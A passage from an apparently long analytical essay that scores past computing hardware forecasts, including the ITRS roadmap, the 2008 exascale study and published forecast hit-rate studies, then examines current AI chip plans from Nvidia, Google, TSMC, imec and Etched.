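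A researcher later asked several industry insiders whether forecasters working on the roadmap's early editions had failed to foresee that clock speeds would stop rising, or had kept ambitious targets until they were certain to miss them. Robert Dennard replied that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", and added, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

The remark makes sense for a company that has to prepare for the next generation. Suppose a supplier can spend $100 million to have a machine ready for a target, and would lose $500 million in sales if the industry reached the target and the supplier had no machine to sell. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of reaching the target is above 20 percent. A roadmap written for such companies can therefore reasonably include targets that the industry will probably miss. Somebody who wants to know what computers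 will be like in fifteen years needs an estimate of the likely outcome, which the tables did not give.

The defence is weaker for the 2001 edition, which also called its figures the industry's "best current estimate". Kahng does not say that the group inflated the 17 percent rate as it did the 8 percent one. It seems fair to count the 2001 clock figures as a failed forecast, and the 2007 figures as a target that the group already doubted.

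### Other lines in the 2001 tables

Clock speed was one of dozens of quantities the roadmap forecast. The next table scores nine other claims made in or around the 2001 edition. Most were about 2016, the last year of that edition's fifteen-year forecast.

| Claim | Forecast | Actual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch of memory chips, 2016 | 22 nm | About 18 nm | Met, slightly early |
| Transistors per square millimetre, fast chips, 2016 | 28.5 million | 25 million in an Nvidia GPU, 16 million in an Intel server chip | 1.2 to 1.8 times too high |
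| New gate insulator in fast processors | 2007 or later | 2007 | Met |
| Transistors with gates on several sides | About 2007 | 2011 to 2012 | Four to five years late |
| Gate length of fast processors, 2016 | 9 nm | About 20 nm | Too short by a factor of two |
| Capacity of a memory chip, 2016 | 64 gigabits | Usually 8 gigabits | 8 times too high |
| Supply voltage of fast processors, 2016 | 0.4 V | About 1.2 V | 3 times too low |
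| Successor to ordinary optical lithography | After the generation of 2007 | 2018 to 2019 | About nine years late |
| 450 mm wafers in volume production | 2013 | None by 2026 | Missed |

The density forecast was very good for one made fifteen years ahead. The GPU is Nvidia's P100, which *Looking to the Future* lists at 15 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres. The roadmap had forecast about 8.8 billion transistors on 310 square millimetres for fast processors. Intel's largest server chip of early 2016 had 7.2 billion on 456 square millimetres, so the forecast was close on transistor count but wrong on chip size, as Yu's forecast for 2006 had been. Kahng reported in 2013 that server chips were growing well beyond the size in the model, partly because designers were adding memory controllers and other circuits that the model left out.

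The roadmap deserves credit for forecasting the new gate insulator, because replacing the leaky silicon dioxide layer required a different material. The 2001 edition forecast the replacement by around 2005 in low-power chips for phones and other portable devices, and Kahng's slides put the change in fast processors at 2007 or later. Intel began selling fast processors with the new material in 2007. The forecast was right about the date for fast processors but wrong about the order, since they got the new material before phones did.

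The forecasts for transistors with several gates were first too early and then too late. These designs wrap the gate around more of the transistor, which helps it switch off fully and leak less current. In 2001 the roadmap's contributors thought manufacturers might use them by about 2007. Later they moved the date to 2015. Intel then announced production in 2011, and ITRS recorded that a leading company was four years ahead of the roadmap.

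The roadmap's older forecast for gate length was better than the one that replaced it. The 1999 edition projected that gates would reach 25 nanometres in about 2013. The 2001 edition brought this forward to 2007, as Semiconductor Digest reported, because manufacturers had begun etching gates narrower than they had printed them. Intel's gates were still about 35 nanometres long in 2007 and reached about 26 in 2012, close to the original date. The 2001 edition had projected a one-time gain as if it would continue. Even in 2024, Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* presented gates shorter than 10 nanometres as a research result.

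Forecasts for memory chips improved with revision but remained too high. An American roadmap table in a talk by the computer architect Sohi, in *Microprocessors*, forecast chips of 256 gigabits in 2014. The 2001 edition lowered this to 64 gigabits in 2016, which was still eight times too high. Most of that error came from chip size, because the forecast was for chips of 238 square millimetres and manufacturers sold much smaller ones. The forecast for bits per square millimetre was only about one and a half times too high.

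The last two rows concern factories. Ordinary optical lithography machines print with 193-nanometre light. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which can print finer lines in a single step but is very hard to generate and is absorbed by air and glass. In 2001 the lithography group expected optical machines to last until the 65-nanometre generation, due in 2007, and EUV was among the leading candidates to replace them. Manufacturers instead kept chips shrinking for another decade by putting water between the lens and the wafer, then printing each layer several times with shifted patterns. In 2013 Kahng still listed the timing of EUV among the industry's great uncertainties.

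A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, so each wafer would yield more than twice as many chips. The industry agreed that this could lower costs, but suppliers would have had to redesign almost every machine in the factory for a handful of customers. In 2013 the lithography company ASML put its work on 450 mm machines on hold, and the industry's joint programme ended a few years later. The roadmap had based its date for the switch to 450 mm on economic need, and its model could not reliably predict whether suppliers would agree to pay for the redesign.

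### How a shared roadmap can make itself true

A forecast that every chip maker reads can change what chip makers do. To print smaller transistors, a factory needs new lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, masks that carry the pattern, and instruments to measure the result. Different companies make these, and each product is of little use without the others. According to the roadmap's 2011 edition, suppliers must deliver their first trial machines two to three years before production starts. A shared date lets each supplier invest in the expectation that the others will be ready.

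The roadmap also influenced public research spending. Kahng reports that government agencies and industry consortia used it to choose research priorities, and that academic papers often opened by citing it as their motivation. Marking a cell red could therefore attract the research that turned it yellow. The 2011 ITRS acknowledged some truth in people's description of the roadmap as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies measured themselves against it.

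But companies also tried to beat the roadmap. The 2001 edition said that chip makers treated its figures as targets to beat, which quickly made many of them obsolete. The 1994 edition had expected a new generation of chip technology every three years, but the industry produced one every two years from 1995 to 2001. According to slides hosted by TestConX, a chip-testing conference, the 2001 edition brought the 90-nanometre generation forward from 2006 to 2004. Intel's 90-nanometre processors arrived in 2004.

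It is hard to say how much of this the roadmap caused. Moore's law had already held for more than 25 years when the first edition came out. The faster pace began soon afterwards, but Intel and AMD were also competing fiercely then, and demand for personal computers was growing fast. No comparable industry went without a roadmap, so there is no baseline for comparison. The roadmap probably made an existing trend more reliable by helping suppliers coordinate their schedules.

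The failures in the 2001 tables show two limits on this effect. Agreeing on a date could not make a transistor with almost no threshold voltage switch off. It also could not bring about 450 mm wafers, because the suppliers would have borne much of the cost while the largest chip makers received most of the benefit. The roadmap helped where progress was physically possible and every company that had to invest could expect to gain.

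The people who made the density forecasts also controlled much of the money and engineering needed to make them true, which weakens the forecasts as evidence of good foresight. ICOT's planners had some control of this kind over their machines, but none over whether customers would buy them.

### Names that ran ahead of sizes

Companies could also appear to beat the roadmap by renaming chip generations. The 2001 edition defined a generation by the half-pitch of memory chips, which is half the distance from one line to the next. It forecast a half-pitch of 45 nanometres for 2010, 32 for 2013 and 22 for 2016, with processors matching memory from 2004 on.

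Intel began selling chips from its "22 nm" process in 2012, four years before the roadmap's date. The tightest wires on those chips had a half-pitch of about 40 nanometres. Interpolating between the roadmap's dates gives about 36 nanometres for 2012, so Intel was slightly behind schedule. Two years later its "14 nm" process reached 26 nanometres, compared with an interpolated figure of about 28. The process names make the roadmap look far too cautious, but its half-pitch forecasts were accurate to within about a tenth both times.

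By 2011 the roadmap's editors had removed the term "technology node" from the document, blaming press releases that announced "node acceleration" without defining it. They also dropped it because no single length could describe the whole industry's progress once memory, flash storage and processors were shrinking in different ways. The editors kept the year of production as the only standard heading and listed each dimension separately.

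Companies kept the nanometre names anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports on a plan from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chip makers. In the plan, the names fall to 0.3 nanometres by 2038, slightly more than the width of one atom. Yet imec expects the spacing between transistor gates to stop shrinking in 2030. Later gains in density would have to come from other changes, such as stacking transistors on top of each other.

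### Who used the numbers

People outside the industry used the roadmap's figures to predict whole computers. Around 2000, Sohi used its transistor counts to predict what a typical processor would look like in about 2010. The tables implied about 30 times as many transistors. Sohi argued that signals on long wires were getting slower relative to transistors, that power was becoming a serious constraint, and that one huge processor would be too difficult to design and check. Sohi predicted a chip with four to eight general-purpose processors and some special-purpose units.

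This was an excellent forecast. In 2010 Intel sold desktop chips with four and six processors and server chips with eight. Its largest desktop chip had about 1.2 billion transistors, 28 times as many as the Pentium 4 of 2000. Sohi also correctly told the audience not to count on new languages or compilers to split single programs among the processors. He relied on the roadmap for density, which was its most dependable forecast, and reasoned separately about power and software.

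Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, used a less dependable forecast from the roadmap. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which argues that computing power grows exponentially and will soon exceed that of human brains, charts microprocessor clock speeds from 1976 to 2016. In the source note, Kurzweil uses the word "data" both for the points up to 1999, which come from a study of real computers, and for those from 2001 on, which come from the clock-speed row in the roadmap's 2002 update.

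When the book came out, more than ten years of the chart were still engineers' projections, which assumed that exponential growth would continue. Intel's clock speeds had already stopped rising the year before. On a logarithmic scale, the real and projected speeds look like one steady trend, so a reader could easily have taken the chart as evidence that the growth was continuing.

The error weakens the chart more than it weakens Kurzweil's main argument, which is about computation per dollar. That measure kept rising after 2005 because manufacturers put more processors on each chip and customers moved suitable work to GPUs. Still, the chart shows how an industry's target can be presented as a forecast in one document and then plotted as data in the next. When a smooth historical curve runs up to the present, readers should check where the measurements end.

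### The end of the ITRS and the record of the IRDS

By 2013 the roadmap was losing contributors. Kahng reported that its resources had not recovered from the recession of 2008 and 2009, and that leading companies were increasingly opting out. Fewer companies remained at the leading edge, and each had more to lose by revealing its plans. University students were "predicting" chip designs that companies had already built but would not share. Kahng warned that as the roadmap became less useful, it would attract fewer contributors and become less useful still.

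The last ITRS report came out in 2016. By then only Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries were making the most advanced processors, and GlobalFoundries dropped out two years later. With so few companies left, each could plan privately with its suppliers, and they needed a public schedule much less than chipmakers did in the 1990s.

The IRDS, the IEEE's successor to the ITRS, covers whole systems, such as data centres and autonomous machines, as well as chips. IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* lists white papers from 2016, full editions in 2017, 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024, and an update for 2025. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) lists Paolo Gargini as the IRDS chairman. He was one of the four Intel engineers who in 1989 forecast the microprocessor of 2000.

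The fifteen-year forecasts in the first IRDS editions cannot be checked until the early 2030s, but one early prediction already can be. A white paper predicted that the usual way of making chips cheaper, by shrinking the gate spacing, the wire spacing and the height of each circuit cell together, would last until about 2024. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* made a much broader claim in its headline, since CMOS is the basic type of transistor circuit in nearly all digital chips.

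The headline was wrong, since TSMC's "2 nm" process, which began mass production in late 2025, still makes CMOS chips. Gianfagna (2024) reported in *TSMC Unveils the World's Most Advanced Logic Technology at IEDM* that the process would run 15 percent faster than the previous generation or use 30 percent less power. The white paper's narrower claim was more accurate. TSMC put the density gain at about 15 percent, compared with 100 percent for a full generation in the past, and much of the improvement came from a new transistor shape. But imec's plan has gate spacing shrinking until 2030, so 2024 was probably too early a date for the end of all shrinking.

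The IRDS white paper also expected gate length to level off at around 12 nanometres, because shorter gates lose control of the current. The 2011 ITRS had forecast a steady fall to 5.9 nanometres in 2026, but the final ITRS report had already replaced that decline with a floor of about 10 nanometres from 2021. Chip makers have not put gates as short as 5.9 nanometres into production, so the final report corrected one of the ITRS's longest-running errors.

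## How often technology forecasts of this kind come true

The Fifth Generation project, Lisp machines, neuromorphic computers and the ITRS are too few cases to establish a base rate, the share of comparable plans that came true. If one of four randomly chosen plans succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 81 percent. These four are not a random sample either. People remember the Fifth Generation project because a government spent about $417 million on it and got no new industry, and they remember the ITRS because a whole industry followed it for two decades.

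People tend to forget less dramatic plans. In 2008 six experts looked back at twenty years of processors presented at Hot Chips, an annual conference. Halfhill (2008) published their discussion in *Microprocessor Hits and Misses* and called the failure rate of new processors "alarmingly high". One of the six, David Patterson of Berkeley, found chips from Motorola and AMD in the old conference programmes that he had forgotten. People probably forget small successes too, since few write about a disk drive that reached its planned capacity on time. A fairer count has to start from a list drawn up before anyone knew the results.

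### Seven processor designs from 1997

The seven rival designs in *Billion-Transistor Architectures* are such a list. A university group proposed each one as a way to use the billion transistors that chips would have within fifteen years. The table shows how each design stood in 2004, when Burger and Goodman reviewed them, and in 2026. A core is a complete processor, and a chip may have several. A thread is a stream of instructions that a core can run.

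| Design | Idea | 2004 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced superscalar | One large core that starts 16 or 32 instructions per clock tick | Missed: about three in PC chips | Partly: about ten in the widest cores |
| Superspeculative | One core that guesses ahead at every step, even the values it will load | Missed | Partly: some Apple chips guess loaded values |
| Trace processor | Several cores that run successive stretches of one program early | Missed | Missed |
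| Simultaneous multithreading | Several threads share one large core | On sale in the Pentium 4 | Standard at AMD, common in servers |
| Chip multiprocessor (multicore) | Four to 16 cores on a chip | Two cores in some IBM servers | Standard, even in phones |
| Vector IRAM | A core for long rows of numbers, with large memory on the same chip | Missed | Missed as proposed |
| Raw | Hundreds of small tiles under software control | Research prototype | Partly: similar layouts in some AI chips |

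In their 2004 sequel to *Billion-Transistor Architectures*, Burger and Goodman found that none of the seven proposed architectures had become dominant. After reading the sequel, Jones wrote in *Billion Transistor CPU Architectures* (2005) that any of them was unlikely ever to go mainstream, because the market would support only x86, the instruction set of Intel's PC chips. That same month, Intel began selling x86 chips with two cores. By 2012, the end of the plans' fifteen-year horizon, multicore and multithreading were both standard in PCs, so two of the seven had succeeded. The count is still two, or 3.5 with half credit for the three partial cases.

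Both successful designs, multicore and multithreading, ran old programs unchanged, and chip makers could add them to processors they already sold. The trace processor also ran old programs, but nobody ever sold one, and experts could not easily have predicted which designs would succeed. In *A New Direction for Computer Architecture Research*, Kozyrakis and Patterson (1998) gave most of the designs a plus, a neutral mark or a minus on five criteria: speed on three kinds of work, software effort and difficulty of design. They did not total the grades, but if a plus adds one point and a minus subtracts one, the trace processor comes first with three points, and multicore and multithreading get two each. Kozyrakis and Patterson also reported that people expected Intel's new IA-64 design, later sold as Itanium, to dominate high-performance processors within a few years, but it never did.

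Their predictions about how people would use computers were far more accurate. In 1998 they predicted that people would carry one small device that combined a phone, camera, computer, pager and video game, connected wirelessly to the web, recognised speech and images, and used much less than two watts. Apple released the iPhone nine years later. Predictions about use can therefore be accurate even when forecasts about the underlying hardware are not.

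In 2004, Burger and Goodman said that the importance of power constraints had been unforeseen. Their 1997 introduction had called minimising power and heat "paramount", but their chart of trends favouring one design over another listed only slow wires, compilers, workloads and design costs. Even people who had seen the problem underestimated it. In *Scaling to the End of Silicon*, Burger (2005) told a supercomputing audience that the era of 40 percent yearly gains in clock speed was over, then sketched an 8 GHz research chip for 2012. Intel's fastest PC chips in 2012 ran at about half that speed.

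### The exascale study

In 2008 the fastest supercomputer, Roadrunner, did a million billion floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractions) per second, or one petaflop. DARPA wanted a thousand times that capability by 2015, from a machine that drew at most 20 megawatts, and asked a group led by Peter Kogge of Notre Dame how to achieve this. According to Kothe (2023), the first such machine was Frontier, which reached 1.1 exaflops (1,100 petaflops) in May 2022. Two Chinese machines may have passed that speed in 2021, but their owners did not submit results to the public ranking.

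The goal was seven years too early, but the study had not endorsed it, and the study's own forecast held up. Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale* quotes the group's finding that current trends were "insufficient" for exascale in the next five to ten years. The most aggressive design the group could sketch with 2013 technology would have drawn 67 megawatts. Kogge (2009) summarized the conclusion about exascale on a slide as "But not at 20 MW!"

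*Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) compares the study with the machines that followed. The study sketched a machine that would do 14.9 billion operations per joule. Summit, a supercomputer of 2018, achieved 14.7 billion, so a machine 6.7 times as large would have reached an exaflop at about 67 megawatts. The efficiency forecast was nearly exact but about three years too early, and nobody funded the larger machine. Frontier did 52.2 billion operations per joule, or 19 megawatts per exaflop, so it met DARPA's power limit, though later than planned.

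The expected date for an exascale computer kept moving later. In 2010 *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* gave 2018 as the delivery date, with a budget under $200 million. By 2014 Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia described 2020 as the community's target. In six years the date had slipped five years from DARPA's goal of 2015. According to Kogge and Dally, extrapolating from the record speeds up to 2008 would also have given 2018, three years closer to the actual date than DARPA's goal.

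The history of the previous project would have given a better estimate still. Kogge (2011) noted that the first petaflop machine came more than 14 years after the first petaflop workshop, in 1994. Adding 14 years to the date of the 2008 study gives 2022, the correct year. One match could be luck, but anybody could have done this calculation in 2008 without knowing about chips.

The study's design was less accurate than its power figure. The design had about 224,000 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), all with the same kind of simple core. Frontier has about 9,500, each with one general-purpose processor and four GPUs. The study predicted that programs would need to do a billion things at once. In OLCF's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021), Al Geist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory recalled that nobody knew how to do this. Large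 GPUs made it manageable because each one handles much of the parallel work internally. Geist also lists the fear that parts would fail faster than the machine could save its work, but this did not become a serious obstacle.

Kogge and Dally list ten things the study got right and seven it missed, a score of 59 percent. Both had worked on the study, so they were assessing their own work, but they judged the result strictly. DARPA had wanted a thousandfold gain in memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Per unit of arithmetic speed, Frontier has less than a tenth of Roadrunner's memory capacity and less than a third of its memory bandwidth. Kogge and Dally concluded that Frontier reached exascale for programs that mostly calculate, but not for programs that depend on memory.

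### Hit rates from 12 to 76 percent

Researchers have scored larger collections of forecasts and reached very different hit rates, mostly because they defined success differently.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists rated fewer than half of these forecasts as good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computers and communication. Forecasters who grade themselves report scores higher than the panel's overall figure. AndyHinesight, the blog of the futurist Andy Hines, gives about 67 percent for Hines and colleagues, and cites Ray Kurzweil's claim to have been exactly right 78 percent of the time.

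*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists assessed the forecasts, making 637 separate judgements. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and tested such a system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. Partly true forecasts earned partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. An update for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), again put accuracy at 76 percent or better, depending on the definition.

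That test is generous because a forecast passes if the technology exists, even if no army bought it or it arrived earlier than predicted. One of the forecasts, from a book published in 2000, was that a drone would carry a laser designator, a device that marks targets for guided bombs. The US Air Force had already flown such a drone over Kosovo in 1999.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts on their timing instead. As Kott and Perconti describe the rule, a forecast passed if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. By this rule, the first two exascale dates fail. The 2020 date passes if "by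 2020" includes all of that year, and otherwise narrowly fails.

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They also found that events were as likely to come early as late. In the cases in this history, however, most of the misses were late, perhaps because people with a project to fund have a reason to promise early dates.

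Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, had written a related report for the US defence department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), that report also found that method and horizon mattered most, and that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than expert opinion. Because the two studies share an author, they are not fully independent evidence.

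*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) applied the hardest test, sales, to the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* named in four lists between 2001 and 2005. Seven were too vague to match with a market. Of the other 33, only four had sales above $10 billion in about 2015, and 14 had less than $100 million. Some would do better today. Funk put sales of natural language processing at $1 billion to $5 billion, and large language models have since made it one of the largest markets in computing.

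| Sample | Forecasts scored | Horizon | Test of success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 29 years for most | A working system exists somewhere | 76% |
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 years | A panel calls it good and timely | Under 50% (computing about 80%) |
| Fye and colleagues, shorter | Not comparable | 1 to 10 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 38 to 39% |
| Fye and colleagues, longer | Not comparable | 11 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
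| Funk | 33 | 10 to 14 years | Sales above $10 billion | 12% |

The ranking roughly follows the difficulty of the test. Forecasters are usually right that engineers will be able to build something, often wrong about when, and seldom right that it will become a large business. In a hardware plan, the 76 percent is relevant to a claim that a machine will exist, and the 12 percent is closer to the odds that a claim about its adoption will come true.

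### How fast the error of a trend forecast grows

A forecaster can also ignore expert opinion and extend a past trend. Farmer and Lafond tested this baseline by hindcasting, which means making forecasts as of past dates and comparing them with what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran one on the inflation-adjusted costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested six rules, and two did best. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

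Moore: cost = B × e^(−a × years)

Wright: cost = B × (units made)^(−b)

The constants B, a and b differ for each technology. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight difference in accuracy, and the two rules' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

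The two rules perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls 20 percent every two years, and both rules give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ when production growth speeds up or slows down. A forecaster who uses Wright's law then has to predict sales as well, and sales forecasts were among the worst forecasts made in the Lisp machine boom.

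Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock of typical size K. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks h years ahead. The variance of the error, which is the square of its typical size, is then

variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

The h inside the brackets comes from the accumulated yearly shocks. The h²/m comes from the forecaster's error in estimating the drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With 37 yearly changes of data, the bracket for a ten-year forecast is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7. With five, it is 10 + 100/5 = 30, so the shorter history more than doubles the variance.

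Real shocks also tend to come in runs, with one good year following another. In more than 6,000 hindcasts, the simple formula gave squared errors that were too small by about a factor of two. Farmer and Lafond corrected it with a number θ for how strongly one year's shock carries into the next, and 0.63 fitted the data best:

variance = K² × [(1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)

For transistors, the drift was −0.50 and K was 0.24. Over ten years, that drift multiplies the cost by e^(−5), so the central forecast is that a transistor will be 148 times cheaper. The term in square brackets is 2.62 × 12.7 − 1.26, or about 32. Dividing it by 1.40 and multiplying by 0.24² gives a variance of 1.32, or a standard deviation of 1.15. Since e^1.15 is 3.2, about two-thirds of such forecasts should be within a factor of 3.2 of the real cost. The 95 percent range runs from 16 to 1,400 times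 cheaper.

The next table repeats the calculation for other technologies in the same data. The fourth row is a present-day case of hardware whose performance per dollar rises 22 percent a year, with 20 years of data and a K taken from Farmer and Lafond's finding that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks. The last column converts the typical error into years by dividing it by the drift.

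| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Cheaper after ten years | Typical error | Typical error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 148 times | Factor of 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 330 times | Factor of 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 90 times | Factor of 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Hardware improving 22% a year | 18% | 7.3 times | Factor of 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 2.7 times | Factor of 2.1 | 7.3 |

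Forecasts about fast-improving technologies have larger errors in cost but smaller errors in time. This may be why forecasts about computers did better than others, a result Fye and colleagues could not explain from their data. Under their 30 percent rule, a ten-year forecast passes if it is off by no more than three years. By a rough calculation, a trend forecast of when transistors will reach a given cost should pass about 80 percent of the time, and one for solar panels only about a third of the time. For hardware that improves 22 percent a year, the pass rate is about half. The timing of advances in computers has probably become harder to forecast since hardware improvement slowed.

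The exascale trend fits this range. Extending it ten years ahead gave a date of 2018, which was four years too early, an ordinary error for computer hardware. DARPA's goal was set only seven years ahead and was missed by seven years.

### Forecasts and technologies that the samples leave out

The cost data come from technologies that survived. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excludes any product that failed in its third year. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Someone betting on a new technology cannot know in advance whether it will improve. The error formula therefore suits transistors or memory chips, but it would be too optimistic for a new kind of device with only a few promising years behind it.

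Vague forecasts are missing too. Kott and Perconti set aside statements such as "growing role of information", and Funk set aside seven of 40. They were right to do so, but forecasts too vague to score can't be counted as having come true. If Funk's seven count as failures, the hit rate falls from 12 to 10 percent.

Few of the scored forecasts are about special-purpose machines that need new software, such as ICOT's machines, Lisp machines and neuromorphic chips. The 1997 designs are the closest thing to a sample of such machines. Of those designs, Raw and vector IRAM required the most work from programmers and compilers, and neither became standard. Two cases are far too few to calculate a success rate, but their outcomes match those of the better-known machines.

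A hit rate also leaves out technologies that the forecasters failed to mention, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation of their study. Funk looked for such cases and found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that *Technology Review* had never listed, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. The magazine had therefore listed at most four of twelve large successes, and a smaller share if Funk's search missed any.

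Companies can fail to foresee their own successes in the same way. At the Hot Chips panel that Halfhill published, Patterson and the former Intel engineer John Wharton recalled that Intel hired talented engineers in the 1970s to design the 432, a processor meant to last for decades. When it fell a year behind, managers ordered a stopgap and wanted a thousand units on distributors' shelves within 52 weeks. Engineers wrote its specification in about three weeks. The 432 failed, but the stopgap, the 8086, became the first x86 processor, and most PCs still use its descendants.

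## What today's AI hardware plans promise and have shown

Current plans for AI hardware range from faster versions of GPUs that customers already buy to chips that calculate with random noise. Some makers have only simulated their designs, others have a device working in a laboratory, and a few sell products that customers run all day.

### Nvidia's and Google's next chips

In March 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's Vera Rubin system would arrive in the second half of 2026, Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027 and Feynman in 2028. These dates were at most three years away, so they were much easier to get right than the forecasts in the ITRS's fifteen-year tables.

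Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems arrived on time. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied rumours of manufacturing problems (Hsiao, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*, 2026), and shipments began the next month. Nvidia forecast $20 billion in Vera Rubin sales for the quarter (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*) and met that forecast (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Those sales were about 19 percent of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue.

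The previous generation, Blackwell, came closer to missing its schedule. Nvidia announced it in March 2024 for release later that year, then had to change one of the masks used to print the chip because too many chips came out faulty. Blackwell sales reached about $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025.

Rubin Ultra looks less likely to arrive as planned. Nvidia designed a new 600-kilowatt rack for it, called Kyber. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis now expects Kyber in 2028, James (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. SemiAnalysis blames the delay on the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack, and says Nvidia dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. Nvidia replied that "our roadmap is intact", but Shilov (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that the reply did not address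 Kyber. Nvidia could still sell the chip in its existing rack in 2027, so a scorer should score the chip and the rack separately.

Name changes also make Nvidia's plans harder to score. In March 2025 Nvidia called the Vera Rubin rack NVL144 because it holds 144 GPU dies. Nvidia now counts pairs of dies instead and calls the same rack NVL72. The Kyber rack, originally NVL576, is now NVL144. A reader comparing old and new slides could easily conclude that Nvidia had halved the number of dies in the Vera Rubin rack, or that Kyber was already on sale.

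Nvidia's performance claims are easier to check than most. A Vera Rubin rack is rated at 3.6 exaflops, as planned, but that is a theoretical peak for arithmetic on four-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis independently benchmarks systems on sale by running real models on them. The tests include long coding jobs by AI agents, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, compared several generations of Nvidia systems with one of AMD's.

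Google gives less notice. It announced its seventh TPU, Ironwood, in April 2025 and opened it to cloud customers that November, and its sixth took about as long. Both arrived in the year Google had promised, but keeping a promise made seven months ahead, when the chip already exists, is little evidence of how well anyone can plan ten years of hardware.

### Transistors from TSMC and imec

TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and many others, has also met its recent production deadlines, though narrowly. It promised to start making "3 nm" chips in the second half of 2022 and did so in the last days of December. "2 nm" production was due in 2025 and began in the fourth quarter.

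But the gains have become much smaller. In April 2025 TSMC announced A14, a process planned for 2028. Compared with "2 nm", it should run up to 15 percent faster at the same power, or use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed, and fit at least 20 percent more logic into the same area. A 20 percent gain in density over three years is about 6 percent a year, compared with 41 percent a year when density doubled every two years. So TSMC can fully meet its component claim even if AI chips benefit little from it.

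imec's dates reach further and have moved. Its 2022 roadmap put the "0.3 nm" generation in 2034, and its 2026 roadmap puts it in 2038. The date slipped by four years in four years. imec does not run the factories, so its dates are closer to targets than TSMC's are.

### Etched's transformer chip

Even if transistors improve slowly, a designer can still gain by giving more of the chip to useful work. The start-up Etched made this argument in June 2024, when it announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers. Etched estimated that 3.3 percent of the transistors in Nvidia's H100 do matrix multiplication. It argued that most of the rest make the GPU programmable. A chip for one kind of model could drop much of that circuitry and use the space for multipliers.

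In 2024, Etched claimed that a server with eight of its Sohu chips would process over 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on Llama 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It said the server would replace 160 H100 GPUs, or 20 per chip. Etched wrote that "Sohu is the fastest chip of all time", but the speed figure was a projection, because the first working silicon did not come back from TSMC until 2026, at least eighteen months later.

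Etched's figure of 500,000 tokens a second is plausible only if it counts input as well as output. Each request in its test had 2,048 tokens of input and 128 of output, and each token takes about 140 billion operations. If the 500,000 tokens were all output, each chip would have to do about 150 petaflops, including the work on the input, which is three times the rated four-bit speed of a Rubin GPU. If the figure includes input, the server would generate about 29,000 output tokens a second.

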